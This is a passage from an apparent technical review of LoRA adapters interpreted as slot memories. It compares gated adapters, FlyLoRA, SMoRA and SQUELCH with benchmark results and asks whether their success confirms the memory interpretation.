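Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Knowledge Injection in Gated LLMs*, also built a memory with slots, but each slot is a complete adapter. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of 50 short paragraphs about fictional characters, along with nine paraphrases of that paragraph. Each adapter's key is an average of the original model's hidden states for its paragraph, taken near the end of the network. The original model computes the same kind of average for each question, and the similarity of that average to the stored keys determines how strongly each adapter acts. An adapter's strength is the same in every layer and for every token.

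The table gives results after all 50 paragraphs. MMLU is the general knowledge test used earlier.

| Method | Questions answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| One LoRA adapter, trained on each paragraph in turn | 0.8% | 47.9% |
| Gated adapters | 72.5% | 61.8% |
| Gated adapters, reciting the paragraph before answering | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| Original model with the paragraph retrieved into the prompt | 82.6% | 62.6% |

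Separate storage clearly helped here, but the single adapter is a very weak baseline, and looking up the original text worked slightly better than separate storage. Stepanyants and colleagues compare each gated adapter to an engram, the group of brain cells that holds one memory.

Like MoRAM, this design has keys, values and separate slots, but each slot is a whole adapter rather than a rank-one component. The key is a vector stored outside the adapter instead of a row of A, and the value is the adapter's entire effect on the model. The rank-one components inside an adapter all serve the same paragraph, and the method doesn't require any of them to hold a distinct part of it. A slot memory built from LoRA can evidently work without rank-one slots.

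*Memory-Integrated Reconfigurable Adapters* departs further from the linear reading. It adds explicit memory modules to a shared network. These modules are modelled on Hopfield networks, which store patterns as stable states that they settle into.

### Choosing components with random keys

Several other systems choose among single components, as MoRAM does. *Each Rank Could be an Expert* (2025) proposes SMoRA, which treats each component of a LoRA update as an expert and selects among them with a learned router. In *Decomposing and Composing*, Fa, Duan and colleagues keep a pool of rank-one experts inside a single LoRA for continual learning with images and text.

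The most revealing comparison is with *FlyLoRA* (Zou, Zang and colleagues, 2025), whose design is based on the fruit fly's sense of smell. A is a frozen, sparse random matrix, and only the components with the largest responses contribute to the output. Training changes only B, so the keys are not learned.

*NeuroLoRA* (2026) objects that fixed keys can't distinguish a river bank from an investment bank, because the vectors that reach the adapter differ too little between contexts. If so, learned keys would have trouble too, since they receive the same vectors. The problem should also be smaller in later layers, after attention has mixed in information from the surrounding words.

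*How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?* (Okonkwo, Castellanos and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on eight tests of common-sense reasoning with LLaMA-3.1-8B. FlyLoRA, whose keys are random, averaged 86.1%, SMoRA 85.8% and ordinary LoRA 84.4%. FlyLoRA had about half as many trainable parameters as ordinary LoRA and about a third as many as SMoRA. This shows that selecting components can help even when their keys are random, but the comparison did not include MoRAM and tested single tasks instead of a long sequence.

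Okonkwo and colleagues also looked at the keys of an ordinary rank-32 LoRA adapter. For a given token, a few components responded strongly. The responses of the rest formed a bell curve about as wide as an untrained adapter's. Setting these weak responses to zero after training preserved accuracy and slightly improved results on MMLU, while removing the same number of components at random hurt performance.

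This is some of the better evidence for selectivity in ordinary LoRA, because the number of strong responses varied with the kind of token, which constant responses would not explain. It may also be relevant to the regrouping problem. Rotating the components would tend to spread a few strong responses over many of them, so the pattern suggests that training favours the list in the file to some extent. Repeating the measurement on rotated lists would be an easy check. However, strong responses alone don't establish what each component responds to, and some components could still respond strongly to nearly every input.

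SQUELCH, a system built on this finding, estimates the level of the weak responses for each token and removes responses below a multiple of that level. On average, 8.6 of 32 components remained, and accuracy rose to 87.0%. A second step corrects for components whose values overlap, so that the system doesn't add the same value twice when two active components supply it. Leaving out this correction, which fully separate slots wouldn't need, lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

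### Does success in use confirm the interpretation?

Lu and colleagues started from associative memory, Zou and colleagues from the fly's sense of smell, and Okonkwo and colleagues from methods for finding signals in noise. All three groups built systems that use a few rank-one components at a time, and all three systems beat ordinary LoRA. Since the groups started from different theories, their success is much stronger evidence for selecting components than for any one theory.

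It also provides little evidence about adapters that have no selection step. One of SQUELCH's ablations suggests that ordinary training would not produce slots. The threshold fell almost to zero when Okonkwo and colleagues let the training loss set it, and 27.9 of the 32 components stayed active, apparently because using nearly all of them made the training examples easier to fit. Accuracy on new questions was about two points lower than with the threshold chosen by their own rule.

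If the memory view is right about MoRAM, learned keys should matter. Lu and colleagues could test this with their existing code by rerunning the full system with A frozen at random values and everything else, including the sharpening, unchanged. If accuracy stayed near 80.9%, the system would not need learned keys, whatever its components store.
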